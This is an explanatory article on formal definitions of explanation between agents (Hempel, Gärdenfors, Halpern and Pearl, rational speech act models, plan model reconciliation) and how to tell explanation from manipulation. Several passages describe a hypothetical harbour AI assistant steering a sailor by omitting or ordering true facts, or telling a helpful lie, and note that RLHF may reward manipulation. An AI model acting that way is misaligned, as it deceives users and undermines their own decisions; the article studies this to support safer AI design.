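# Defining explanation between agents and distinguishing it from manipulation

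## What it means to explain something to someone, and why manipulation looks similar

To explain something to someone is to help them understand it, for example why the lights went out, how a vaccine works or what a contract requires of the person who signs it. Manipulation is illegitimate influence on a person's beliefs, wishes or actions, though people who study it disagree about what makes influence illegitimate. The two are usually easy to tell apart, but this gets harder as the gap in knowledge grows, because a speaker who knows far more than the listener has to decide what to leave out, and the listener can hardly check that decision. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now often know far more than their users, so researchers in AI safety have looked for definitions exact enough that a machine could explain things to people without manipulating them.

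### Explanation between facts and between agents

"Explain" can describe a relation between two facts that holds whether or not anyone is listening, as in "Low air pressure explains the storm." It can also describe an act involving a speaker and a listener, as in "The harbour master explained the storm to the crew."

Philosophers of science long treated explanation mainly as a relation between facts. In an influential 1948 theory, Carl Hempel described an explanation as an argument whose premises state some initial conditions and at least one law. The event to be explained follows from these premises, or at least becomes very probable. For example, an infant's cells have three copies of chromosome 21, and any infant with three copies has Down's syndrome, so this infant has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives this example and a well-known objection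 to the theory. Whenever a barometer falls rapidly, a storm is coming, so Hempel's scheme wrongly allows the barometer to explain the storm. Nearly all of Hempel's successors took the objection seriously, and many concluded that explanations have to cite causes.

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen argued that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", and that the interests and background assumptions of the person asking determine what counts as a good answer. Peter Achinstein went further and defined the act of explaining. On his definition, a speaker S explains a question q by uttering u only if S intends u to make q understandable by giving the listener the knowledge that u expresses a correct answer. Philosophers call theories of this kind pragmatic, a word that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*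 connects with particular speakers addressing particular audiences for particular ends. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, Achinstein denied that van Fraassen's theory was genuinely pragmatic.

An explanation can fail even when every statement in it is correct. Someone who asks why the power has gone off at home usually wants it back on, and Maxwell's equations won help with that. Most people who hear that light travels at 186,000 miles per second learn only that the number is large. Saying that light could circle the Earth seven and a half times in a second gives them something to compare it with. Gaszczyk's *Helping others to understand* builds this dependence on the audience into a norm that a proper explanation puts its audience in a position to understand the thing explained. An expert can break the norm by misjudging what students already know or by clearing up a point that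 never puzzled them. The speaker therefore needs a model of the listener as well as of the subject.

### A small model of a listener

An agent model describes an agent by its beliefs, its goals and its rule for choosing actions. For example, a sailor deciding whether to go out this afternoon might give a storm a probability of 0.2 and calm weather a probability of 0.8. These possibilities and their probabilities make up the sailor's belief state. The probabilities are called the prior because the sailor holds them before getting new evidence.

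Then the barometer falls. The sailor knows that it falls before every storm and also on one calm day in eight. Bayes' rule gives the new probability, the posterior:

P(storm | fall) = P(fall | storm) × P(storm) / P(fall) = (1 × 0.2) / (1 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67

Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 days, 20 are stormy and 80 are calm. The barometer falls on all 20 stormy days and on 10 of the calm ones, so a storm follows 20 of the 30 falls.

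A utility function represents the sailor's goals by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose a calm trip is worth 10 to the sailor, a trip in a storm −30, and staying ashore 0. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Before looking at the barometer, the sailor expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 from sailing, which is more than 0, so the sailor goes. After looking, the sailor expects about −17 from sailing and stays ashore. Staying ashore becomes the better choice when the probability of a storm passes 0.25.

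Working out what would happen if somebody interfered with the barometer requires a structural causal model, because probabilities do not determine the answer. The model is a set of variables, with an equation for each showing how it depends on the others. Three variables are enough for this example.

- Pressure is low on 30 days in 100, for reasons outside the model.
- The barometer falls exactly when pressure is low.
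- A storm comes on two-thirds of low-pressure days, depending on a further chance factor, and on no other days.

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the equations for the other variables unchanged. If a child turns the barometer's needle down by hand, that replaces the barometer's equation but not the equations for pressure and storms, so the probability of a storm remains 0.2. Seeing the needle fall by itself raises the probability to 0.67. If somebody could force the pressure down, the probability would also rise to 0.67, because storms depend on pressure. The causal model thus has the direction that Hempel's scheme lacked.

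It also shows a kind of misunderstanding that forecasts do not reveal. A sailor who thought that falling barometers cause storms could assign exactly the right probabilities to storms, but would still try to prevent one by holding the needle up. Explaining storms to that sailor means correcting an equation, and more weather data would not help.

### The same behaviour from a teacher and a manipulator

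Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described in 2019 how an entirely well-meaning speaker that is more intelligent than you would tell you something important. It would simplify, omit irrelevant details and some arguably relevant ones, stress whatever helps you follow, and play down whatever would only confuse you. A clever manipulator would do all of this too. Armstrong argued that honesty doesn't distinguish them either, because a speaker can manipulate people with nothing but the truth, and even with the whole truth, by choosing the order in which to present it.

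Suppose the sailor's harbour runs an AI assistant that has two pieces of information: the barometer is falling, and a weather ship to the west reports clear skies. The ship reports clear skies before one in ten storms and eight in ten calm days. Of the 30 days with a falling barometer, 2 stormy days and 8 calm ones also have a clear report, so the probability of a storm given both facts is 2 in 10. That is back below 0.25, so the sailor should go. If the assistant mentions only the barometer, the sailor puts the probability of a storm at 0.67 and stays ashore, even though everything the assistant said was true.

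A listener who follows Bayes' rule should reach 0.2 whichever fact comes first. But *Raising AI, Chapter 12* describes a conservatism bias: people who see a misleading partial truth first do not revise their beliefs enough when new evidence arrives. Suppose the sailor updates fully on the first report but only half as far as warranted on the second. With the barometer first, the sailor goes to 0.67, then halfway back towards 0.2, ending near 0.43, and stays ashore. With the ship first, the sailor drops to 0.03, then rises halfway to 0.2, ending near 0.12, and sails. The assistant tells the whole truth both times, but it cannot avoid choosing an order.

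Gaszczyk reports an experiment, run with a colleague, in which participants read about speakers giving the same false explanation. In one version the speaker thought it was better for teaching, and in the other the speaker wanted to deceive. Participants attributed lying to the deceivers to a significantly higher degree. Lying is narrower than manipulation, but the experiment suggests that people rely heavily on knowing a speaker's motive, which is often in doubt when the speaker is an AI system.

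### Why almost any goal gives a reason to influence people

An AI system that chooses its words by expected utility treats a message m like any other action. It predicts what the listener will do on hearing m, weighs each possible action a by its own utility function U, and picks the message with the highest total:

EU(m) = Σ P(a | m) × U(a), summed over the listener's possible actions a

Unless U is the same for every action, some messages will usually do better than others, so the system has a reason to steer the listener. A harbour assistant that earns mooring fees gains if the boat stays tied up, so it mentions the barometer and omits the ship. An assistant that shares the sailor's own utilities reports both facts, or simply advises going out. Both assistants run the same calculation and choose words for their effect on what the sailor does.

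Armstrong added that a system may also care about people's mental states directly. Any friendly AI would prefer people to be happy rather than miserable, which also gives it a reason to influence their minds. So even well-designed systems would have this incentive.

Some researchers want to remove an AI's incentive to manipulate. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a system can understand the world deeply without preferring any particular outcome. The design, developed for the non-profit AI safety lab LawZero, pursues intelligence while limiting the system's goals and its means of acting. It is less clear that such a system could teach. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that the kind of AI he studies, modelled loosely on the human brain, cannot explain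 something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener ends up understanding it, because it has to notice confusion and plan how to clear it up. That planning aims to change the listener's beliefs, and Byrnes points out that beliefs and desires are entangled, so a plain fact can change what a person wants. His argument seems right for hard subjects, where the first attempt at an explanation rarely works. A system could perhaps recite settled facts without caring whether the listener understands them.

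Current training methods are a more immediate reason for worry. Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, told Communications of the ACM that models show human behaviours, including deception, because developers train them to imitate or please people. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that Bengio chaired, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, may reward the model for manipulating those people. People can rate an answer that only makes them feel well informed as highly as one that informs them.

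### Three tests for a definition

According to the same report, experts often contrast manipulation, which influences someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. Bengio and colleagues call this distinction "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. They also expect that efforts to curb manipulation could make AI systems less useful for education. Byrnes regards the problem as unsolved and doubts that a definition useful for building safe AI exists.

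There are nonetheless many proposed ways to distinguish explanation from manipulation. Some are based on the speaker's aims and methods. Armstrong has proposed giving the listener an exam, and also holds that any distinction must depend partly on human values. Three tests help compare these proposals.

A definition of explanation should count good teaching as explanation. Gaszczyk describes a primary-school physics teacher who presents the Bohr model, in which electrons circle the nucleus like planets. The teacher knows the model is false but expects a more accurate one to confuse the class. Gaszczyk argues that the pupils still gain some genuine understanding of the atom. Achinstein's definition excludes this lesson because it requires a correct answer. Philosophers can dispute whether the pupils' gain counts as understanding, but classifying the lesson as manipulation would mean classifying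 much of schooling the same way. Treating every omission as manipulation would extend that label to all schooling, since all teaching leaves things out.

A definition of explanation should also exclude steering someone by choosing which truths to tell them, as when the harbour assistant withholds the ship's report. Some omissions are harmless, such as not telling the sailor who manufactured the barometer. The difference is that the ship's report would have changed the sailor's decision. This is easy to say in the example because the sailor's utilities are fixed in advance. When a conversation also changes what the listener wants, there is no longer a single decision that the listener would have made if told the omitted fact.

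Finally, someone who knows less than the speaker should be able to apply the definition. The sailor does not know that the ship has sent a report, so only the assistant can tell whether it left out anything that mattered. Asking the sailor later whether the advice was welcome does not solve this because, as Byrnes notes, a successfully brainwashed person is happy to have been brainwashed. Schools can check what a teacher has conveyed because the examiner knows the subject at least as well as the pupil. When an AI system knows more than everyone who might examine its listeners, nobody can check what it has conveyed in the same way.

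## Explanation defined by the listener's beliefs and decisions

In 1980 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a statement explains a fact to someone if it would have made the fact less surprising before that person learnt it. The proposal uses two belief states. One is the listener's present state, which includes the fact. The other is the state the listener was in before learning it. Write P for probabilities in the present state and P⁻ for probabilities in the earlier one. The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, restate the definition as three conditions under which X explains F:

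- P(F) = 1. The listener is certain of the fact.
- 0 < P(X) < 1. The listener does not yet know whether X is true.
- P⁻(F | X) > P⁻(F). Knowing X would have made the fact more probable.

The explanatory power of X is the size of the increase, P⁻(F | X) − P⁻(F).

Gärdenfors's example is a woman called Victoria who turns up with a tan. Suppose that a friend, before seeing her, gave a probability of 0.1 to her having been on holiday in the Canary Islands, and expected a tan with probability 0.9 if she had gone and 0.1 if she had not. The probability of a tan was then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. "She was in the Canaries" would have raised it to 0.9, so the statement has an explanatory power of 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. It explains nothing to a friend who already knows she went, or to one who knows that it rained there all week.

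The same question can therefore need different answers for different people. Gärdenfors also imagined a Mr Johansson who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about asbestos but not about his job needs to hear about the job, while someone who knows only about his job needs to hear what asbestos does to lungs.

The definition is weak because it measures only probability. Suppose the sailor from the harbour sleeps through the fall of the barometer, wakes to a storm, and allows a small chance that the needle was stuck. News that the barometer fell would have raised the probability of a storm from 0.2 to about 0.67, so the definition wrongly counts the barometer's fall as an explanation of the storm, as Hempel's theory did. The same problem arises with Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills. A listener who knows what the pills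 do, but not that this man could never have become pregnant, will be less surprised that he didn't after hearing that he took them. Halpern and Pearl report another defect. "Victoria is tanned and her brother owns a boat" makes it certain that Victoria is tanned, so it has the highest possible explanatory power, provided the friend was unsure about the boat.

### Halpern and Pearl's four conditions

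Halpern and Pearl also define explanation relative to the listener's beliefs, but they replace the increase in probability with causation. They rely on actual causes, which are events that made a difference to the outcome. In the simplest cases, the outcome would not have occurred without the event. This test fails when either of two events would have been enough on its own, so they also count an event as a cause if it would have made the difference with certain other variables set differently, subject to some restrictions.

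The listener holds open a set of situations, each of which fixes the value of every variable. In the basic version the listener knows the causal model and is unsure only about the values. A statement X explains F to this listener if four conditions hold:

- **EX1.** F is true in every situation the listener holds open.
- **EX2.** In every open situation where X is true, X is a cause of F.
- **EX3.** No smaller part of X satisfies EX2.
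- **EX4.** X is false in at least one open situation and true in at least one other.

A house has burnt down. Let R = 1 if the roof was thatched, D = 1 if there was a drought, W = 1 if the wiring was faulty, and F = 1 if the house caught fire. A fire starts if the roof is thatched and there is a drought, or if the wiring is faulty. The listener knows this rule and that there was a fire, so EX1 holds. Five situations are still possible: faulty wiring alone, a thatched roof and a drought without faulty wiring, faulty wiring and a thatched roof without a drought, faulty wiring and a drought without a thatched roof, and all three together.

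"The wiring was faulty" is an explanation because it is a cause wherever it is true (EX2), has no parts to remove (EX3), and is false in one of the five situations (EX4). "The roof was thatched" fails EX2 because the roof played no part in the open situation with a thatched roof, wet weather and bad wiring. "The roof was thatched and there was a drought" passes, but adding "and the front door was blue" violates EX3. "The wiring was faulty" fails EX4 for a listener who has already read the electrician's report, so it is not an explanation for that listener.

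Rejecting "the roof was thatched" outright seems harsh, so Halpern and Pearl allow partial explanations. The goodness of a partial explanation X is the probability that X caused the fact, given that X is true and the fact occurred. Their measure of explanatory power is the same probability calculated from the listener's beliefs before learning the fact. Suppose that, before hearing of the fire, the listener gave thatch a probability of 0.5, drought 0.4 and faulty wiring 0.1, all independent. The probability of the fire was then 0.28, and the three answers have the following scores.

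| Answer | Probability, given the fire | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty wiring | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| Thatched roof | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Thatched roof and drought | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Under Gärdenfors's definition, learning about the thatch would have raised the probability of a fire to 0.46. Halpern and Pearl get 0.40 because they exclude cases in which the wiring burnt down a thatched house in wet weather. Under their definition, a falling barometer scores zero as an explanation of a storm, since it never causes one.

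Halpern and Pearl give no rule for combining these numbers, and they acknowledge a tradeoff between them. A more detailed answer tends to have more explanatory power but to be less likely to be true. One number is not enough to judge an explanation. For example, if the listener gives even a tiny probability to oxygen being absent, its presence becomes a very good partial explanation of a fire, though it has almost no explanatory power.

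Whether a fact has an explanation also depends on which variables the model includes. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with no picture. The only fault the owner can name is a broken tube, but the picture sometimes fails for other reasons, so the missing picture has no full explanation in that model. Adding a named variable for the other reasons creates one. They remark that people have introduced gods in this way, and that doctors name clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations. A speaker could exploit this by offering a listener a new name that adds very little information.

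### The thatched roof

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard of Stanford University use another house fire as a counterexample in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*. The listener knows that the roof was thatched and that it had not rained for weeks, but does not know what kinds of things make houses burn. The thatch was the cause, and when the listener asks why the house caught fire, most people would say that the best answer is "it had a thatched roof". That answer fails EX4 because the listener already knows the roof was thatched. It also fails EX2 because the listener still considers possible a causal model in which only drought matters.

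One possible reply is that the words mention the roof but convey something new, that thatch spreads fire, and that this causal information is the real explanation. Harding and colleagues find that this reply leaves the other conditions without a clear purpose. If the definition describes what a listener learns from an answer, it is hard to see why the answer should be as small as possible, since a good explanation should teach more. Halpern and Pearl have a general version of their definition for listeners who are unsure of the causal model, in which an explanation pairs causal information with a statement of fact. But that version still requires the statement of fact to be unknown, so it does not cover the thatched roof case either.

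Joseph Halpern still holds that an explanation should tell the listener something new. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) addresses a problem this view creates. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so on this account every listener already knows them all and nobody can explain one. Yet we can explain why 4373 is the sum of two squares. It is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and by Fermat's two-squares theorem every such prime is the sum of two squares. Halpern's solution is to let the listener consider impossible situations possible, such as one in which 4373 is not prime. This works for someone who has not checked whether 4373 is prime, but it would not help the listener who already knows that the roof was thatched.

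Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, also make the listener's beliefs part of the definition. They start from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan. They argue that a definition must also include the listener's prior belief in each fact the speaker could offer. They use this to examine why what large language models (LLMs) write is hard to explain well. One difficulty is that an LLM's output depends on billions of numerical parameters, and hardly any user has beliefs about those for an explanation to build on. The thatched roof example suggests that beliefs about single facts are not enough, because the listener there lacks a belief about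 how two facts are connected.

### Explanation as help with a decision

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) models a conversation in which a speaker answers a "why" question to help the listener make a decision. The model scores the answer by how much it helps with that decision, rather than by whether it has a fixed list of properties. It comes from the rational speech act framework in linguistics and psychology, in which speakers and listeners reason about each other.

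Suppose the listener is a neighbour who also has a thatched roof and is wondering whether to replace it. She thinks four causal models of the fire are possible: only the roof mattered, only the drought mattered, both were needed, or either was enough. She wants to keep her roof if thatch is harmless. The payoffs below come from Harding and colleagues, and the probabilities are chosen so that she is exactly undecided.

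| | Roof only | Drought only | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her probability | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Reward if she replaces the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward if she keeps it | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Keeping the roof has an expected reward of 1/2 − 3 × 1/6 = 0, the same as replacing it, so without advice she has no reason to prefer either. In reality, both the thatch and the drought were needed. The speaker knows this and can truthfully say either "because the roof was thatched" or "because of the drought". (Harding and colleagues instead give all four models the same probability. A neighbour who always picks the best option then replaces the roof whatever she hears, and the two messages differ in effect only for someone who makes occasional mistakes.)

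The model starts with a literal listener, who takes "F because X" to mean that X was an actual cause of F. She drops every causal model in which that is false and rescales the rest:

P₀(model | message) ∝ P(model) if the message is true in that model, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The explanation "Because the roof was thatched" eliminates the drought-only model and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Keeping the roof is then worth −1, so she replaces it. The explanation "Because of the drought" instead eliminates the roof-only model, which raises the drought-only model to 0.6 and leaves the other two at 0.2 each. Keeping the roof is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she keeps it.

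The speaker works out these reactions in advance. The value of a message is the reward that the listener will actually get from what she does on hearing it, less the cost of the message:

V(message) = Σ P(action | message) × R(action, true model) − Cost(message), summed over her possible actions

Since both were needed, the message about the roof is worth 0 and the message about the drought is worth −1, so a cooperative speaker mentions the roof.

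Next comes the pragmatic listener, who knows that the speaker reasons in this way. She asks how likely the speaker was to choose this message under each causal model:

P₁(model | message) ∝ P(model) × P(speaker chooses the message | model)

A cooperative speaker would mention the drought only if the roof had played no part. So a pragmatic listener who hears about the drought becomes certain that thatch is harmless, while the literal listener gave that a probability of 0.6.

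The goodness of an explanation is the reward the pragmatic listener gets after hearing it, minus the reward she would have got by acting on her prior beliefs. When both causes were needed, a coin toss gives her an average of −0.5.

- "Because the roof was thatched": she replaces it and gets 0, so goodness is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.
- "Because of the drought": she keeps it and gets −1, so goodness is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5.

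She already knew both facts, and the two statements are equally true. The difference between them comes entirely from the decision she faces.

The model also accounts for answers that give only a cause the listener already knows. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he wonders whether another is that he forgot Charlie's birthday. He asks a friend, who has time for only a few words and says "because you were late". Bob infers that the birthday did not matter, because the friend would have mentioned it if it had. With Harding and colleagues' payoffs, this answer has a goodness of 1, because Bob had only a 50/50 guess about how to apologise and is now certain. His inference from what the friend left out is sound only if the friend is trying to help.

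Speakers are usually brief because saying more takes effort. Telling the neighbour that thatch and drought were both needed would lead her to the same decision as mentioning only the thatch, so even a little extra effort rules out the longer answer. In another example, two flatmates have both been drinking Bob's milk, and he wants to know whom to confront. Naming both is worth 1 to him. Naming one leaves him guessing about the other and is worth 0.5 on average. The speaker should name both unless the extra effort outweighs the gain of 0.5.

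This gives a simple account of why experts explain the same event differently. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson described a death in a carriage accident, which a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that what makes an answer relevant depends on the context. Harding and colleagues think all four experts cite parts of one large causal model, each choosing the part their usual audience can act on.

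### When the speaker does not know the listener's goals

People often ask why something happened without a particular decision in mind, and the speaker may not know what the listener wants. If the speaker can list the likely decisions, the model adds up the rewards from each, weighted by how likely the listener is to face it. Sometimes the same answer is best for opposite goals. A neighbour who secretly hopes the house will burn down for the insurance money needs to know about the thatch as much as one who wants to protect the house.

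When no such list is available, Harding and colleagues use a game as a stand-in. The listener picks one variable, X, to intervene on before the background conditions are drawn at random. The listener scores a point if some intervention on X would change whether the fact, F, holds. The expected score for picking X is therefore the probability that such an intervention exists.

Suppose that 10% of houses are thatched and that, independently, there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so picking the roof scores 0.6. Picking the drought scores 0.1, because changing it makes a difference only when the roof is thatched. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is no drought, which gives 0.4, and changing the drought makes a difference only when the roof is not thatched, which gives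 0.9. A helpful speaker should therefore name the rare cause when both are needed and the common cause when either is enough. People do this in several experiments that Harding and colleagues cite, and the model reproduces the pattern without any special assumption about rare events.

In the game, a true answer can also do harm when no particular decision is at stake. If the four causal models have equal probabilities and both causes are needed, a listener who gets no answer has no reason to prefer either variable and scores 0.35 on average. The listener picks the roof after hearing about it and scores 0.6, a goodness of 0.25, but picks the drought after hearing about that instead and scores 0.1, a goodness of −0.25.

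The game measures control over the fact. That suits a householder worried about fires, but it seems a poor substitute for what an astronomer wants from an explanation of a supernova. Harding and colleagues stress, however, that the decisions in their model can be very abstract, and they name scientific explanation as a subject for future work.

### A test with treasure maps

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues tested the idea that a good explanation is one that helps the listener act. They studied explanations of how to do something, not of why something happened. Fifty people saw complete maps of small grid-shaped dungeons and wrote messages to help a partner find a hidden treasure. The partner would see only the squares nearby. The 1,200 messages, written for 24 maps, averaged 21 words.

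To score a message without asking anyone's opinion, the researchers had an LLM, DeepSeek-R1, translate it into a small program that indicated which moves to favour and which places looked promising. A simulated agent with the same limited view then followed the program, and it asked for a new translation when it got stuck. The score had three parts:

U = −α × (number of new translations) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that reached the treasure)

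The weights α, β and γ are zero or more. For each map, the researchers used the scores to select a good, a medium and a bad message. They registered their predictions and then tested the messages on new participants. Fifty people rated how helpful the messages were, another 50 searched for the treasure without a message, and 150 searched with one message per map.

The scores predicted both how people rated the messages and how well they searched. Each increase in quality, from bad to medium and from medium to good, raised the ratings by about 18 points on a 100-point scale. Any message shortened the search by nearly eight steps on average, and each increase in quality saved almost four more. Length alone hardly predicted the ratings. Searches took about 25 steps when the message specified which moves to make, compared with 34 when it did not. Writers wrote more for maps full of corridors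 and dead ends, where a wrong turn wastes many steps, but not for maps where the treasure was just further away.

Fifteen messages pleased human raters but did badly in the simulation, and 19 did well in the simulation but not with raters. Messages in the first group were twice as long, and 60% of them gave exact step counts, compared with 16% in the second. Zhou and colleagues mostly attribute the mismatch to the translation, which one misaligned step could ruin, and they conclude that translators should get better at recovering what wordy people mean. The mismatch is still a reason not to judge explanations by ratings alone, since raters may give credit for looking thorough.

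These results support the decision-based account under conditions that favor it. Everyone wanted the treasure, the writers knew this, and the number of steps measured success. No writer had a reason to send their partner the wrong way.

### A speaker with its own reward

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker is perfectly cooperative and knows the true situation. They say that future work could drop both assumptions. Dropping cooperation only requires replacing the listener's reward in the speaker's formula with the speaker's own.

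Suppose the speaker is a thatcher who earns 1 if the neighbour keeps her roof and 0 if she replaces it. The thatcher predicts her reactions as before. Mentioning the roof is now worth 0 to the thatcher and mentioning the drought is worth 1, so the thatcher says "because of the drought". This is true, but it leaves the neighbour 0.5 worse off than silence would have. If she takes the thatcher for a cooperative speaker, she becomes certain that her roof is safe. The same reasoning lets Bob learn from what his friend leaves out, but here it makes a true statement more misleading than its literal meaning.

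The formula also does not require the message to be true. If the roof had been the only thing that mattered, the thatcher would still blame the drought. A cooperative speaker avoids falsehoods only to the extent that they lead the listener to worse decisions.

If the neighbour knows the thatcher's motive, she can protect herself against a thatcher who would blame the drought whatever had happened. She learns nothing from the claim, so she is back to tossing a coin. It is harder to protect herself against a thatcher who never says anything false. She can still rule out only the roof-only model, which leaves the drought-only model with a probability of 0.6, so her best choice is to keep the roof.

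### Whether helping the listener is enough

One possible rule is that a speaker explains when the message raises the listener's reward and manipulates when it lowers it. This rule correctly classifies the harbour assistant, which mentions the falling barometer but omits the weather ship's report, as manipulating the sailor. Given both facts, sailing is worth 2 to the sailor, who would have sailed if the assistant had said nothing. After hearing only about the barometer, the sailor stays ashore and gets 0. The rule also allows the teacher to use the Bohr model, as long as the pupils do better with it than without it.

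But the rule would accept helpful lies. Suppose the assistant knows for certain that a storm is coming, and the sailor, who is about to leave, asks why the other boats are tied up. The assistant could falsely answer that the harbour master has closed the harbour. This would keep the sailor ashore and save 30 units of reward, exactly as much as a true warning would. Most people would call the lie deception, and many would call it manipulation, even though it helped the sailor.

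The rule would also condemn honest mistakes and bad luck. An assistant that reports every fact it has, and correctly puts the chance of a storm at 67%, makes the sailor miss a pleasant trip if the day stays calm. Harding and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the speaker knows the true situation. If the speaker doesn't, the natural fix is to calculate the expected gain from the speaker's own beliefs. The verdict then depends on what the speaker believed, which an outsider may be unable to find out.

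Zero is also a doubtful threshold for separating explanation from manipulation. Suppose a tin-roof seller truthfully tells the neighbour that thatch burns and tin does not, but doesn't mention a cheap spray that would make her thatch just as safe. She ends up better off than if she had heard nothing, so the message counts as an explanation, even though the seller chose it to make a sale. Requiring the best possible message would classify the seller as a manipulator, but it would do the same to every teacher who could have put something better, because the formula does not include why a speaker fell short.

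The listener also cannot apply the rule herself, because calculating how good a message is requires knowing the reward in the true situation, and she is asking because she does not know the true situation. Someone better informed could do the calculation for her, as Zhou and colleagues could because they had the maps, but there may be no such person to examine an AI system.

Finally, the rule assumes that the listener has fixed goals and that the speaker knows them. Suppose the thatcher also talks so warmly about life under thatch that the neighbour comes to value it more than safety. Keeping the roof is now worth 1 to her whatever causes fires, so she keeps it. The thatcher's words have a goodness of −0.5 by the neighbour's original goals and +0.5 by her new ones, and nothing in the formula favours one set of goals over the other.

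## Explanation as correction of the listener's model, and its overlap with lying

Some listeners know every relevant fact and still misunderstand, like the sailor who thinks that falling barometers cause storms. That sailor needs a corrected model of what causes storms. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) bases its definition of explanation on such corrections. The paper is about automated planning, the branch of AI in which a machine looks for the best sequence of actions to reach a goal. Earlier planning systems mostly justified their plans in terms of their own models, which the paper compares to a soliloquy. In model reconciliation, the speaker instead works out where the listener's model differs from its own and corrects enough of it for the listener to see that the plan is the best one.

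### The definition

A planning model consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, some preconditions and some effects. The speaker is usually a robot and the listener a person who supervises it. Write R for the robot's model and H for what the listener takes that model to be. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A set of changes E is a complete explanation of π if three conditions hold:

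- C(π, R) = C*(R). The plan is the cheapest in the robot's model.
- C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E). After the changes, it is also the cheapest in the listener's model.
- Every change in E moves H towards R. The robot may add only what is in R and remove only what is not.

Suppose a robot has to reach a casualty in a hospital after an earthquake, while a commander outside follows its progress on an old floor plan. The robot goes through the east wing. The commander wonders why, because the plan shows three shorter routes behind the west door.

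| Route | Time | Robot's model | Commander's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 3 minutes | Rubble blocks it | Clear |
| Central corridor | 4 minutes | Rubble blocks it | Clear |
| South corridor | 5 minutes | Rubble blocks it; fire door open | No rubble; fire door locked |
| East wing | 8 minutes | Passable, full of smoke | Passable, no smoke |

The models differ in five ways: three piles of rubble, the fire door and the smoke, which does not slow the robot down. The commander expects a three-minute route, so the robot's plan looks five minutes too long. If the commander learns about the rubble in the north corridor, the gap shrinks to four minutes, because the central corridor still looks clear. Chakraborti and colleagues would already call this an explanation, though an incomplete one. If the commander learns about the rubble in both the north and central corridors, the gap closes,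 because the commander thinks the fire door shuts off the south corridor. No single correction or other pair closes the gap, so these two form the smallest complete explanation.

A robot could also correct only the parts of the listener's model that concern the actions in its own plan. In this example, it would talk only about the east wing, and the commander would still not know what was wrong with the shorter routes.

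The corrections can concern how actions work as well as where things are. The Fetch, a real robot with a long arm, has to tuck its arm in and crouch before it moves. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block and drive off. Telling them "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain the extra step. Halpern and Pearl's definition had trouble with a listener who knew about the thatched roof but not that thatch spreads fire. In model reconciliation, the speaker can supply the missing rule.

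### Searching for the smallest correction

The algorithm starts from the listener's model, applies true corrections one at a time, and computes the optimal plan in each resulting model. It tries small sets of corrections before large ones and stops as soon as the robot's plan is optimal. In the hospital example, five differences give 2⁵ = 32 possible models, but the search needs at most 16 of them: the original, five with one correction and ten with two. To save time, it prioritizes corrections that bear on the robot's plan or on the plan the listener currently expects.

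The number of models doubles with each additional difference. In one test problem about stacking blocks, Chakraborti and colleagues' search for the smallest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. Explanations in the problems about blocks and planetary rovers needed only one to three corrections out of a possible ten, but delivery problems with five differences needed three to five, depending on whether the search was exact.

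Besides being complete, short and easy to compute, an explanation should ideally be monotonic, meaning it stays complete whatever further true corrections the listener receives. The robot's two corrections are not monotonic, because if the commander later learns that the fire door is open, the south corridor will look like a five-minute route and the detour will be puzzling again. The robot can prevent this by also mentioning the rubble in the south corridor, and those three corrections are the smallest monotonic explanation.

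In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with maps of a disaster site. In one study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's map. Participants who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Those also told to use as little information as possible mostly gave smallest complete explanations. Many participants added written comments, and participants were less confident that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary.

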